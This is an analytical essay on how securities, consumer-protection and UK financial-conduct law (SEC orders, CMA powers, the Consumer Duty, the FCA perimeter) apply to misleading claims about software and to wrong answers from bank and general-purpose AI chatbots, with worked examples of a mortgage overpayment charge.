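Wealthfront offered American clients tax-loss harvesting, in which its software sold investments that had fallen in value so that clients could use the losses to reduce their tax. If an investor buys the same or a substantially identical investment within 30 days, the sale is called a wash sale and the tax authority temporarily disallows the loss.

From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, a paper on Wealthfront's website stated that the firm monitored all the accounts it managed for each client "to avoid any transactions that might trigger a wash sale". Its software did not do this, and wash sales could happen when it rebalanced a portfolio or when a client asked for a trade. They happened in at least 31% of the accounts using the service, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018).

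The wash sales had little effect on most clients. According to the SEC, they made up about 2.3% of the tax losses that the service harvested between 2014 and 2016. Wealthfront replied, in a statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures*, that the average client's annual harvesting yield was 5.67% instead of 5.8%. That difference of 0.13 percentage points matches the SEC's figure, since it is about 2.3% of 5.8. If the yield means losses as a share of the portfolio, a client with $100,000 would have missed $130 of losses that year, worth $39 at a 30% tax rate. The amount varied between clients, since many accounts had no wash sales.

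The SEC fined Wealthfront $250,000, only partly for the wash-sale statement. Wealthfront had also republished favourable tweets by employees, investors and others with a financial interest without disclosing that interest, and had broken disclosure rules when it paid bloggers about $97,000 to find clients.

The SEC did not have to prove that Wealthfront intended to deceive clients, even though the statute uses the word "fraud". Simple negligence is enough under section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act, and section 206(4), which covers misleading advertisements, does not require intent either. The SEC described Wealthfront's breaches as wilful, but in American securities law a firm acts wilfully if it knows what it is doing, even if it does not know that it is breaking a rule. Wealthfront settled without admitting or denying the findings.

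The SEC understandably thought Wealthfront had been negligent. The firm had no written procedure for checking that its paper matched what the software did, and somebody could have caught the mismatch by comparing one sentence with the code. The same check would work on a bank's claim that its chatbot is "always up to date with our latest fees", and a regulator could prove that claim false without reading thousands of conversations.

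### Schwab's cash holdings

Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, but made money from clients' cash. The law firm Seward & Kissel explains that Schwab put a fixed percentage of each account into cash and deposited that cash with its own bank, which lent it out.

InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022) reports that portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash from March 2015 to November 2018. A $50,000 account would hold $3,000 to $14,700 in cash at those rates. If the cash earned five percentage points a year less than the other investments, it would cost the client $150 to $735 a year.

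Schwab told clients it used a disciplined method to set the amount of cash and sought "optimal returns". Its own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Charles Schwab Subsidiaries to Pay $187 Million to Settle SEC Charges* (2022). Three Schwab companies settled with the SEC, also without admitting or denying the charges. The SEC used the same part of the Advisers Act as it had against Wealthfront, so it did not need to prove intent to deceive.

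Of the three cases, Schwab's is the most like bad advice. Clients could see how much cash they held, and the claim that they paid no advisory fee was true, but Schwab misled them about why it had chosen that amount of cash. A bank's chatbot could do the same if it called the bank's own savings account "the best place for your money" because the bank had instructed it to promote that account.

Schwab's settlement was about $186.5 million, though it is usually reported as $187 million. Retirement Income Journal's *Robo advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* gives the $186.5 million figure in its text, despite its headline. NYU Law's enforcement database lists $45,907,541 of the total as disgorgement, the repayment of improper gains. The civil penalty was $135 million, and the remaining amount, about $5.6 million, was interest.

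### The law on a chatbot's answer

British law on misleading practices is now closer to Australia's rule than to the American negligence standard. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans a trader from giving consumers false or misleading information that is likely to change the average consumer's decision about a product. In civil proceedings the regulator does not have to prove intention or negligence, but in a criminal case a trader can defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable precautions.

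The decisions the Act protects include whether to exercise a contractual right, so it covers answers given after the sale, which the Misrepresentation Act generally does not.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition and consumer agency, can now decide that a firm has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The law firm Ashurst points out in *Free agent?* that this power covers misleading practices whether a human or an AI carries them out.

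Under the CMA's guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a firm is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions must be accurate about prices, products and rights. A service that uses AI to find the cheapest deals should tell customers how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and whether it has links with suppliers. Trivago would have failed on at least the last two disclosures.

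Much of the guidance is about training, testing and monitoring, but a firm that does all three could still break the law. The Act has no general exception for firms that tested their software, and RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. It is safer to read the guidance as advice on avoiding misleading answers and quickly correcting any that occur.

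In its accompanying research, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA argues that the effect on consumers' decisions matters, not the novelty of the technology. It is particularly concerned that agents could steer people towards products that make a business more money but suit them less. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) repeated that the usual consumer rules applied. It added that such agents raised questions for other regulators, including the FCA.

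EU law is similar. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the basis for the earlier British rules, requires member states to let courts or regulators stop a misleading practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. Germany implements it through the unfair-competition law that Aesthetify broke when its chatbot invented qualifications for two doctors.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It must prove that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, but it does not need to prove intent. Its best-known AI cases are about what firms claimed their systems could do. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted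 against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was 53% accurate in independent testing.

These FTC cases resemble Wealthfront's because a person wrote an incorrect claim about the software. They provide less guidance on answers the software composed itself. In the burst-pipe example, the insurer's written policy was right and its chatbot was wrong. To prove this, a regulator would need the transcripts or would have to test the chatbot with questions of its own, because comparing one advertisement with one set of data would not reveal the error.

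### Is one wrong answer a commercial practice?

Under the leading European case, one wrong answer to one customer can count as a "practice", even though the word suggests something a firm does repeatedly. A chatbot could therefore break these laws with a single misstatement. In that case, a Hungarian cable television subscriber wanted to cancel at the end of the period he had paid for, and asked his provider, UPC, when that was. UPC gave him the wrong date, and he ended up paying two providers for the same few weeks, at an extra cost of less than €20.

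In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that giving a customer the wrong date was a misleading commercial practice, even though UPC had misinformed only one person and had not meant to. It did not matter that he could have found the right date himself. A service chatbot that gets a date or a fee wrong makes almost exactly the same mistake as UPC's human clerk.

The English Court of Appeal had already reached a similar view in *R v X Ltd* (2013), where it held that a commercial practice can arise from a single incident, depending on the circumstances. The 2024 Act also defines a commercial practice in terms of an act or omission by a trader. American law on investment advisers is at least as broad, because the provisions the SEC used against Wealthfront cover "any transaction" and "any act". In Trivago's case, Moshinsky counted the breaches in the millions, which makes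 sense only if each misleading display was a separate breach.

There is some authority on the other side. In the *UPC* case, Advocate General Wahl had advised the Court of Justice that an isolated mistake was not a practice. Australian judges may ask whether conduct would mislead a "not insignificant number" of consumers. That question is odd when only one person saw the chatbot's answer, but it could make sense if it covered everyone who might ask the chatbot the same thing.

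Separating the UK ban from the power to enforce it resolves most of the disagreement. A single wrong answer can probably break the ban, but the CMA can impose fines only where a practice harms the collective interests of consumers, which normally means that other people have received or might receive the same answer. The CMA's guidance describes problems of this kind, such as an agent that "keeps giving people the wrong information" about their cancellation rights.

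This is a sensible limit, because liability without fault could otherwise be very harsh on firms that use chatbots. Suppose a firm's chatbot answers a million questions a year and misleads customers in one case in a thousand. The firm would break the law 1,000 times, and the theoretical penalty would be A$10 billion at the A$10 million maximum per breach that applied in the later part of Trivago's case. No court would impose that, and Australian judges often treat many related breaches as one course of conduct and choose a penalty that is enough to deter the firm and others.

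The limit would work less well if the thousand errors were all different. A regulator could say the chatbot was generally unreliable, but each customer would have a separate complaint. The insurer's 400 identical answers about empty houses would make a much simpler case.

### Who receives the money

These payments, which newspapers often call fines, did not all go to the same place. Trivago paid its A$44.7 million to the Australian government. Moshinsky found no evidence that Trivago had compensated anyone, and gave this as a reason for a substantial penalty. Wealthfront's $250,000 went to the US Treasury, and its clients received a copy of the order. If they sued, Wealthfront could not use the fine to argue for lower damages.

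Schwab's $187 million, including the civil penalty, went into a Fair Fund, an account the SEC uses to pay harmed investors. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) could therefore describe the whole amount as a payment to clients.

The CMA can order both a fine and redress. In a June 2026 settlement, an online retailer agreed to pay a £0.7 million penalty and about £0.6 million to customers over how it presented optional services at its checkout (Marks Electrical, *Conclusion of CMA Investigation*). In the same month, the CMA fined StubHub nearly £900,000 for hiding compulsory ticket fees and ordered refunds for more than 50,000 customers (Young, 2026, *StubHub stung for nearly £900k as the CMA cracks down*). Between April and mid-October 2026, the CMA imposed a total of more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million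 in redress (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*).

| Case | To the government | To customers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivago | A$44.7 million | Nothing |
| Wealthfront | $250,000 | Nothing under the order |
| Schwab | Nothing | About $186.5 million |
| Marks Electrical | £0.7 million | About £0.6 million |
| CMA orders, April to October 2026 | Over £11.8 million | Over £2.3 million |

A fine has some advantages over compensation. It can deter a firm even when each customer lost only A$22, and the regulator does not have to find those customers. Trivago could not have repaid people easily, because for most booking sites it did not know which clicks had led to a booking. Courts can also set a penalty well above the customers' losses, so that misleading people is unprofitable even if the firm is often not caught.

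But even a fine of 10% of the insurer's turnover would leave the woman with the burst pipe £8,000 out of pocket. The Financial Ombudsman Service could award her the money without anyone having to prove a wider pattern first. An airline passenger like Moffatt would depend on a redress order or a lawsuit. EU countries must give consumers harmed by an unfair practice a right to individual remedies, including compensation, but each consumer generally has to make the claim.

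A firm with complete chat logs could identify the customers it misled more easily than Trivago could, so it has little excuse for paying a fine to the government without also compensating those customers.

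## A bank's service chatbot under the UK Consumer Duty

The UK Consumer Duty requires financial firms to act when they learn that they have caused customers foreseeable harm, and to pay redress where appropriate. A bank that finds misled customers in its chat logs therefore cannot ignore them just because none has complained. The Duty also covers problems that penalties for misleading statements mostly don't cover, such as a chatbot that gives accurate answers but never lets a customer reach a person.

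### From fair treatment to good outcomes

For about twenty years, British conduct regulation rested largely on two of the regulator's principles, Principle 6 on fair treatment and Principle 7 on clear communication. The Consumer Duty replaces both wherever it applies. Its overarching rule, Principle 12, requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View* (2022) gives the start dates as 31 July 2023 for products still on sale and 31 July 2024 for closed ones. The FCA sets out the rules in *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty* and describes them there as a "higher and more exacting standard" than the old principles. Firms must now check what happens to their customers as well as treat them fairly.

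Three cross-cutting rules explain what Principle 12 means. A firm must act in good faith, avoid causing its customers foreseeable harm, and help them pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover four outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. Following the outcome rules is not always enough, because the cross-cutting rules also apply to situations that the outcome rules leave out.

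### A £600 mistake

Suppose a woman owes £200,000 on a fixed-rate mortgage and asks her bank's chatbot how much she can repay this year without a charge. The chatbot tells her 20%, but the limit on her mortgage is 10%. She repays £40,000, which is £20,000 over the limit, and the bank charges her 3% of the excess, or £600.

The wrong answer falls most obviously under consumer understanding. The bank's communications must give customers the information they need to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions, and must not mislead. This applies after the sale and in any channel, so it covers a chatbot's answer about a mortgage she took out years ago.

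The bank has further duties when it deals with a customer one to one, whether in a branch, by phone or in any "other interactive dialogue", which seems to include a chatbot conversation. Where appropriate, it must tailor the information to her and ask whether she understands it. Asking would not have helped here, because she understood the answer and it was wrong. Tailoring might have helped, because if the chatbot had access to her account, it could have given her the limit in pounds and the charge for exceeding it. If she had not logged in, it should at least have told her that limits differ between mortgages.

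Once the bank knows about the error, it must investigate and correct it. If a better chatbot answer would not be enough to protect customers, the bank must also change its other processes.

One such process is the payment screen. Under the consumer support outcome, a bank has to include "appropriate friction", meaning steps that slow customers down to protect them. The bank's systems calculated the £600 charge after she paid, so they could presumably have calculated it before. A screen showing "This payment will cost you £600" would have protected her whatever the chatbot had said. The missing warning may be better evidence of a breach than the chatbot's wrong answer, because the bank chose to leave it out for every borrower.

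The bank may also have broken the rule on foreseeable harm. The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) treats harm as foreseeable if a prudent firm acting reasonably could have predicted it, given what the firm knew or should have known at the time. The harm here seems to meet that test, because borrowers often ask about overpaying, language models are known to get figures wrong, and the charge follows automatically if a borrower pays too much. The bank might argue that nobody could have predicted this particular answer to this customer, but that seems too narrow. The argument fails after the first complaint, because the bank then knows about the error.

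A firm does not have to protect customers from risks they understand and accept. A borrower who knows about the charge and decides to pay it anyway has no complaint under this rule, but the woman with the £600 charge did not know about it.

The FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations* contrasts bad faith with honesty and "fair and open dealing", so an honest mistake is not bad faith. The bank's response to the mistake could be, for example if staff confirmed the error from the transcript and then told the customer that her mortgage terms were correct all along. The FCA also regards it as bad faith for a firm to do the same job better when the firm benefits, unless there is an objective reason. A bank would struggle to give such a reason for testing its chatbot thoroughly on mortgage applications but hardly at all on mortgage repayment.

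The rule on supporting customers' objectives matters if she tells the chatbot why she is asking, for example that she wants to clear her mortgage before she retires. A helpful reply would suggest paying £20,000 now and another £20,000 when the next annual allowance begins. But the Duty does not require a firm to give advice where it otherwise would not, so a reply that gave the correct limit without this suggestion would probably not break the rule.

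The other two outcomes have less to do with the wrong answer. The bank must design its mortgages for the people it sells them to and make sure they offer fair value. A chatbot's incorrect description of a 3% charge does not make the charge poor value. But if the bank finds that many borrowers are paying the charge by accident, it should ask whether the mortgage works as they expect.

### When the bank must look for other customers

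One complaint is enough for the bank to start looking for other affected customers. Its monitoring must be able to show whether the bank has harmed any customers, and it must have a process for finding the root cause when customers get poor outcomes. How widely it should search depends on why the chatbot answered "20%".

| Why the chatbot answered 20% | Who else may have received the wrong answer |
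|---|---|
| It found a page about another mortgage that does allow 20% | Borrowers with a 10% limit who have asked about overpaying since the bank added that page |
| The bank lowered the limit on new mortgages but left an old page online | Borrowers with newer mortgages who asked after the change |
| The model made up the figure, although the bank's documents were correct | Perhaps nobody, but the bank should check its other answers about overpaying and a sample of those about other charges |

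When the bank finds a customer it has harmed, it must investigate, decide what remedy is appropriate and offer it. It must also promptly explain what went wrong and tell the customer they can complain if they disagree with the decision. If it has no way to contact someone, it must take all reasonable steps to reach them. Not everyone will be due money, and a borrower who read the wrong answer but never overpaid might need only a correction and an apology.

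The Consumer Duty's requirement to put harm right without a complaint goes further than the guidance firms followed during the PPI scandal, which told them to consider compensating people who had not complained. But the requirement covers only foreseeable harm. A bank could claim that the chatbot's first few errors were unforeseeable, compensate the one borrower who complained, and pay nothing to those who asked before her. The FCA would probably have little sympathy for the bank, since the customers all received the same answer and paid the same charge.

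### One wrong answer is not always a breach

A firm has to meet the standard that could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm doing the same business for the same kind of customer. The FCA accepts that this will not always give every customer a good outcome. A prudent bank takes more care when the sums are large, the product is complicated or the customer is especially exposed to harm, so it should be more careful with mortgage charges than with branch opening hours.

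Suppose two banks' chatbots give the same wrong answer about overpaying a loan. The first bank had tested its chatbot on common repayment questions, shows borrowers any charge before they pay, and finds the error in a weekly check. It may well have complied with the Duty. The second bank had done none of this and learns of the error from an angry customer four months later, so it almost certainly did not comply.

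The Duty's reasonableness standard makes it less strict than the law on misleading practices, under which a regulator need not prove carelessness. The Duty may also be less strict than Principle 7, which the Ombudsman could apply even to a firm that had taken reasonable steps. The Duty also forbids misleading communications, but this ban must be interpreted by the standard of a prudent firm.

The woman may still win her complaint against the careful bank. An ombudsman can decide that the bank should bear the cost of its wrong answer even if it had good controls, because it chose to use the chatbot and collected the £600.

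Her exact loss depends on what she would have done with the right answer. Suppose she would have paid the second £20,000 four months later, when her new allowance began. Paying early saved her £300 in mortgage interest at 4.5%, but cost her £233 in savings interest at 3.5%. Her net loss is therefore £533 (£600 − £300 + £233). Refunding the full £600 would be simpler and cost the bank only £67 more.

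The Financial Services and Markets Bill could change this result. If the Ombudsman must find that a firm acted fairly whenever it complied with the relevant FCA rules, the careful bank could argue that it met the prudent-firm standard and owes her nothing. Parliament would then have made a standard that sensibly limits when a firm breaches the rules into a reason for refusing compensation. How often customers were refused compensation on this ground would depend on what the FCA expects of a prudent bank with a chatbot.

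The FCA is unlikely to take action over a single £600 error. In its June 2026 consultation paper, *Consumer Duty*, it wrote that it would prioritise serious breaches over technical ones with little potential to harm customers. The paper proposes removing most customers outside the UK from the Duty and replacing the 2022 guidance, with any new rules due in the first quarter of 2027. It leaves the aim of good outcomes for retail customers unchanged.

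### Why she cannot sue under the Duty

The FCA can exclude particular rules from the right to sue under section 138D. It has excluded every rule in the part of its handbook that contains the Duty, as the FCA's *PRIN Sch 5 Rights of action for damages* confirms. The woman therefore cannot sue the bank for breaking Principle 12, the cross-cutting rules or the outcome rules.

The FCA considered a right to sue when it created the Duty. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA confirms final rules for new Consumer Duty* (2022), the FCA left the possibility open and kept it under review. Brown and Campbell, writing in New Law Journal, questioned whether it was fair to let consumers seek redress from an ombudsman but not a court, when they could sue over other FCA rules.

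For a £600 loss, this makes little practical difference, since the Ombudsman is free and a lawyer might cost more than she could recover. It matters more to someone whose loss exceeds the Ombudsman's limit. It also gives judges fewer chances to decide what the Duty requires, so banks and customers must rely more on the FCA's guidance. On the other hand, "good outcomes" is a very broad standard for a lawsuit, and fear of being sued could lead banks to restrict their chatbots to reading out terms and conditions.

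She may be able to sue under the mortgage rules instead. The FCA's *MCOB 3A.2 The fair, clear and not misleading rules* requires a firm to take reasonable steps to communicate fairly and clearly, and the FCA's *MCOB Sch 5 Rights of action for damages* allows private individuals to sue over breaches of most mortgage rules. She would have to show that the bank's steps were not reasonable, so the careful bank would have a good defence.

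A disclaimer would not help a bank much. Under the FCA's *MCOB 2 Conduct of business standards*, a mortgage lender must not try to exclude its regulatory duties or liabilities in any communication with a customer. The lender can warn borrowers that its chatbot makes mistakes, but a notice disclaiming responsibility for the chatbot's answers could itself break the rules.

Customers can sue over breaches of specific rules like these, so they lose a right to sue if the FCA removes one because the Duty already covers the same conduct. Bishop (2024) raised this issue for the Transparency Task Force, a campaign group, in *Review of FCA requirements following the introduction of the Consumer Duty*, when the FCA was considering which rules it could remove.

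### Customers who cannot reach a person

Suppose the woman returns to the chatbot and types, "You told me 20%. I want my £600 back." The chatbot replies with a paragraph about the 10% limit. She rephrases the request and gets the same paragraph. Her first message already counted as a complaint, but nobody at the bank has seen it.

In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency for consumer finance, published a report on banks' chatbots. The CFPB estimated that about 37% of Americans had used one in 2022, and found that the ten largest commercial banks all had them. Customers had complained of getting stuck in loops of unhelpful answers with no way to reach a person. The agency warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot gave inaccurate information or failed to recognise that a customer was exercising a legal right.

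The report created no rules. In October 2023 the CFPB issued an advisory opinion on large banks' duty to answer customers' requests for information about their accounts. One of its examples of a possible breach was making customers deal with a chatbot that did not understand their request. In May 2025, under a new administration, the agency withdrew the opinion along with more than 60 other guidance documents. The statute remained in force, but the CFPB no longer had official guidance in place that using such a chatbot could violate it.

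British customers have firmer protection because the Consumer Duty's consumer support outcome forbids unreasonable barriers when they want to enquire, switch, claim, complain or cancel. A chatbot that keeps repeating the same paragraph to someone trying to complain is probably such a barrier, even if the paragraph is true.

The FCA allows a bank to sell a product with only digital support, and no phone line, if the bank makes this clear before the sale and the support works. But the regulator thinks firms that do this will probably need some way for customers to speak to a person in real time about fraud, technical faults and other complex or sensitive problems. It gives the example of a payments firm whose support it judged ineffective. When the firm froze customers' accounts, they could contact it only by online chat, where questions went unanswered and one adviser after another joined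 and asked the same things.

A bank can make that mistake when a chatbot hands a customer over to its staff. Suppose an adviser takes over the woman's chat but cannot see the earlier conversation. The bank has since corrected its website, so the adviser finds the 10% limit there and tells her she must have misread it. Reaching a person would have helped her only if the adviser had received the transcript.

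These failures are worse for vulnerable customers, meaning people whose health, circumstances or abilities put them at greater risk of harm. Firms must help staff recognise signs of vulnerability and make it easy for customers to disclose what they need. Suppose a borrower tells the chatbot that her husband, who always dealt with the mortgage, died last month, and asks what happens if she misses a payment. If the chatbot only described the late fee correctly, it would answer her question but not respond to most of what she told the bank. A prudent bank would offer to let her speak to a person and make sure she did not have to explain the death again.

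Chat is sometimes the better channel for a vulnerable customer. The FCA also describes someone with mental health problems who had lost control of their finances and found it easy to communicate with their bank by web chat. The adviser made them feel understood and arranged appropriate help. A bank should not assume that vulnerable customers want to phone or that they can use a chatbot.

Average results can hide these problems. If 95% of customers get what they need from a chatbot, but only 70% of those who mention a bereavement do, the overall figure will still look good. The bank must monitor whether some groups get worse outcomes than others, and act if they do.

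### Does AI need its own rules?

Mills examined how well the Duty works at five levels of AI independence. At the first three, people use AI as a tool, work with it, or consider its recommendations before deciding. At the fourth, AI prepares an action for a person to authorise, and at the fifth it acts continuously within limits while a person monitors it. Mills concluded in July 2026 that the Duty "operates effectively" at the first three levels, becomes more complex to apply at the fourth, and comes under real pressure at the fifth.

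The mortgage chatbot is at one of the lower levels because the woman decided to make the payment herself. Her case shows that the Duty can work effectively in Mills's sense even when a customer is misled. His conclusion is about how easily firms and regulators can apply the rules. He did not measure how often chatbots give wrong answers or how often banks correct them.

Now suppose she authorises an AI agent to pay spare money into her mortgage. It pays £2,000 a month from January and reaches her £20,000 limit in October. By the end of December it has exceeded the limit by £4,000, and the bank charges her £120. She agreed to the arrangement once, eleven months before the first charge, and did not decide to make either of the payments that caused it. Mills expects firms to find it difficult to show that such customers understood what they had agreed to. He adds that one-off consent may not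 be enough for an agent that keeps acting, and that the customer may be harmed before noticing.

Firms and other respondents to the Mills Review largely supported keeping the current framework. They wanted the FCA to explain more clearly how to apply it, for example what evidence would show good outcomes when every customer has a different conversation. Mills did not recommend a separate set of AI rules, and the law firm Freeths, in *FCA’s Mills Review*, advises firms not to expect one soon. Freeths adds that the FCA planned to publish guidance on good and poor AI practice later in the year.

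In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI, which it thought could expose consumers to serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI.

Critics have a good argument that specific AI rules would provide more certainty. A bank may disagree in good faith with its regulator about what a prudent firm would do, but it would find it much harder to dispute a rule that customers must be able to reach a person after two failed answers. Customers could understand such a rule, and the FCA could check compliance quickly. If the FCA put the rule in its mortgage or banking rules instead of the Duty, customers might also be able to sue over breaches.

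The usual reply is that detailed rules go out of date. A chatbot rule written in 2020 might have required staff to approve every scripted answer, which would make little sense for a language model. Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, said in his speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that he expected to need detailed rules in some areas but thought traditional rule-making would no longer work in others.

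The wrong answer about the 20% limit does not seem to need a new rule, because existing rules already forbid misleading information and the bank can correct the chatbot and show the charge before payment. The case for a specific rule is stronger for customers' access to a person, where the requirement would be simple and unlikely to become outdated quickly. It is also stronger for agents that act continuously. A rule could require the agent to stop and ask before it makes any payment that triggers a charge, which would have saved the woman £120 without anyone having to decide what she understood in January.

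## ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots outside financial regulation

Suppose the woman with the mortgage had asked ChatGPT, instead of her bank's chatbot, how much she could overpay, and had received the same wrong answer of 20%. The bank would still charge her £600, and she could complain that its payment screen did not warn her. But the Consumer Duty would not cover ChatGPT's answer, and she could not take OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

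General-purpose chatbots fall outside financial regulation because they respond to prompts on all sorts of topics and "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice, research, or decision-making", according to the notes to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a press release about a survey. A tool that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit.

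The same language model can therefore be inside the regulatory perimeter in one product and outside it in another. A start-up that put a language model on a website called Pension Adviser would probably need authorisation, even if ChatGPT would give the same person the same answer.

### How the legal tests apply

Suppose a 29-year-old woman pays £20 a month for a general-purpose chatbot. She uploads her bank statements, says she has £15,000 and hopes to buy a flat in two years, and asks what to do with the money. The chatbot tells her to put £12,000 into a named technology fund. A year later the fund has fallen by 25% and she has lost £3,000.

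The company behind a chatbot needs authorisation only if it carries on a specified activity. The most relevant one is advising on investments, which broadly means advising someone on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. If a chatbot names a fund and tells a user to buy it, that looks like advice, and even like a personal recommendation if the chatbot has the user's bank statements. For most authorised firms, only personal recommendations count as regulated investment advice. The definition is wider for companies without authorisation, so a chatbot company could not avoid it just by ignoring users' circumstances.

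The advice must also concern a specified investment. Shares, funds and personal pensions count, but gold coins do not. Oddly, recommending a savings account is not a regulated activity, so when ChatGPT told Which? about a savings product that did not exist, the answer would have been outside the perimeter even if a human had given it. Mortgages and debts have their own regulated activities, and Mills notes that the boundary between advice and guidance causes similar problems there. A single chat about what to do with £15,000 could therefore cross the perimeter several times.

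The "by way of business" test is harder to apply, because a company that sells chatbot subscriptions is a business but may not be in the business of financial advice. Mills points out that the FCA can regulate an activity whoever carries it on, "even a dentist". A dentist who mentions a good fund to one patient has not become a financial adviser, but one who regularly charges patients for pension reviews probably has. The chatbot company is somewhere between the two, because it charges nothing extra for answers about money but routinely gives them to anyone who asks.

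The restriction on financial promotions is separate, and a company can break it without giving advice. An unauthorised business must not invite or induce people to invest unless an authorised firm has approved the content or an exemption applies. A balanced answer to a user's question is probably not an inducement, but "buy now, before the price rises" might be. Approval is hardly practical for a chatbot, because it writes its answers during the conversation and a firm can't approve them in advance.

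### Do chatbots already give regulated advice?

Some lawyers disagree with the FCA's position that people who use general-purpose AI for investment decisions are not receiving regulated advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) of FS Legal Solicitors notes that the regulator accepts that this use is growing and has warned that the AI may mislead people. Fatchett thinks the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny" and tested it by asking several widely available models for financial advice.

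The woman saving for a flat is a good example for his side. A human who charged her £20 a month to read her bank statements and tell her to buy a particular fund would need authorisation. Her subscription also makes it harder for the company to argue that it is not acting commercially.

The best reply is that the company supplies a tool rather than carrying on an advice business. The customer chose the subject, provided the facts and asked for a recommendation, and she could have used the same £20 service for recipes or help with a job application. A company that sells spreadsheets does not advise everyone who uses one to compare funds. English law also excludes from regulation some advice that customers seek from businesses abroad, which could matter for American AI companies.

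The spreadsheet comparison has limits, because a spreadsheet doesn't recommend funds. The reply is convincing for a free chatbot that mentions a fund in passing, but much less so if the company stores a subscriber's bank statements, knows that many people use the product this way, and advertises it as help with money. That company has arguably set the tool up for financial advice, even under the FCA's test.

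That test also gives companies an awkward incentive. The chatbot would have given a better answer if its developers had made it ask about her debts and when she needed the money before it named a fund. But a chatbot that asks an adviser's questions looks more like a tool designed to give advice, so the company might be legally safer leaving those questions out.

If Fatchett is right, AI companies would have to become authorised or stop their chatbots from recommending investments to people in the UK. Only about 9% of UK adults receive regulated advice in a year, according to the FCA figures Mills uses, and simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that many people would be better off following a model's advice than carrying on as they are. These findings are a good reason to be careful about changing the regulatory perimeter, but they do not settle what the present law means.

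### What users think protects them

Mills commissioned Yonder Consulting to survey 5,026 UK adults with a current or savings account. The online survey ran from 21 to 29 April 2026, with quotas for age, income-related characteristics such as housing, and other factors. About 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% agreed.

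Yonder also asked what would happen if something went wrong after someone used a general-purpose tool for financial advice. Only 40% correctly answered that there was no formal recourse. The other 60% includes people who said they did not know, so it does not measure how many expected compensation.

The FCA's own survey separates these groups better, but it covers a narrower population. On 24 July 2026 the regulator questioned 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. It found that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% wrongly thought the Ombudsman or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme would compensate them for bad AI advice. These findings may not hold for a retired couple with a cash ISA.

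People seem to care about protection. In the April survey, 67% were concerned about a lack of it, and "clear protections if something goes wrong" was what people most often said would make them more willing to use AI. One consumer Mills quotes asked, "Is there regulation or any back up? Or is it on you still?" With general-purpose chatbots, responsibility still falls mostly on the user.

Neither survey measured how many people had lost money. Wrongly expecting compensation harms a user only if the chatbot gives her bad advice and she follows it.

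### How often the answers are wrong

In the best-known British accuracy tests, experts at Which? gave five tools overall scores of 58% to 67% on personal finance questions in 2026.

An error in another 2026 test relates more directly to the regulatory perimeter. *AI Chatbots Giving Millions of Brits Financial Advice Nobody Approved* describes a study published in March that asked chatbots for the safest way for a beginner to invest in cryptocurrency. Claude wrongly said that the exchange Binance was registered with the FCA. In 2021, the FCA had ordered Binance to stop regulated activities in the UK.

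This mistake is worse than an outdated tax rate because it misleads users about their protection if anything else goes wrong. A beginner might deposit money with Binance because she believed the FCA supervised it. She could check the FCA's public register in a minute, but she would have little reason to look if she thought she already had the answer.

One bad answer is weak evidence of how often chatbots make this mistake, and tests of AI models go out of date quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models (the most capable ones) between late 2025 and July 2026. A useful test would need to ask the versions people currently use many questions, and repeat each question several times because the answers vary.

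The chatbot recommended shares to the woman saving for a flat, although she needed the money in two years. This would have been a mistake even if all its facts were correct. An accuracy test would catch it only if the examiners gave the chatbot her circumstances and marked the recommendation as well as the facts.

### The Mills recommendation and the FCA's response

Mills found that AI puts pressure on the regulatory perimeter before it does so on the Consumer Duty. Once a general-purpose tool makes recommendations, it can start to resemble an adviser without having an adviser's obligations, even if a person still makes the decision. Regulated firms told Mills that the rules prevented them from offering similar personal help. ChatGPT can go further than a pension provider's chatbot, which has to stop at targeted support unless the provider takes on full advice duties.

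Mills published his report on 6 July 2026. His first priority recommendation was that the FCA review general-purpose language models outside its regulatory perimeter within three to six months, so the review should finish by 6 January 2027. He wanted it to examine how people use these tools for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and how the tests for advice, business and financial promotion apply to a conversation.

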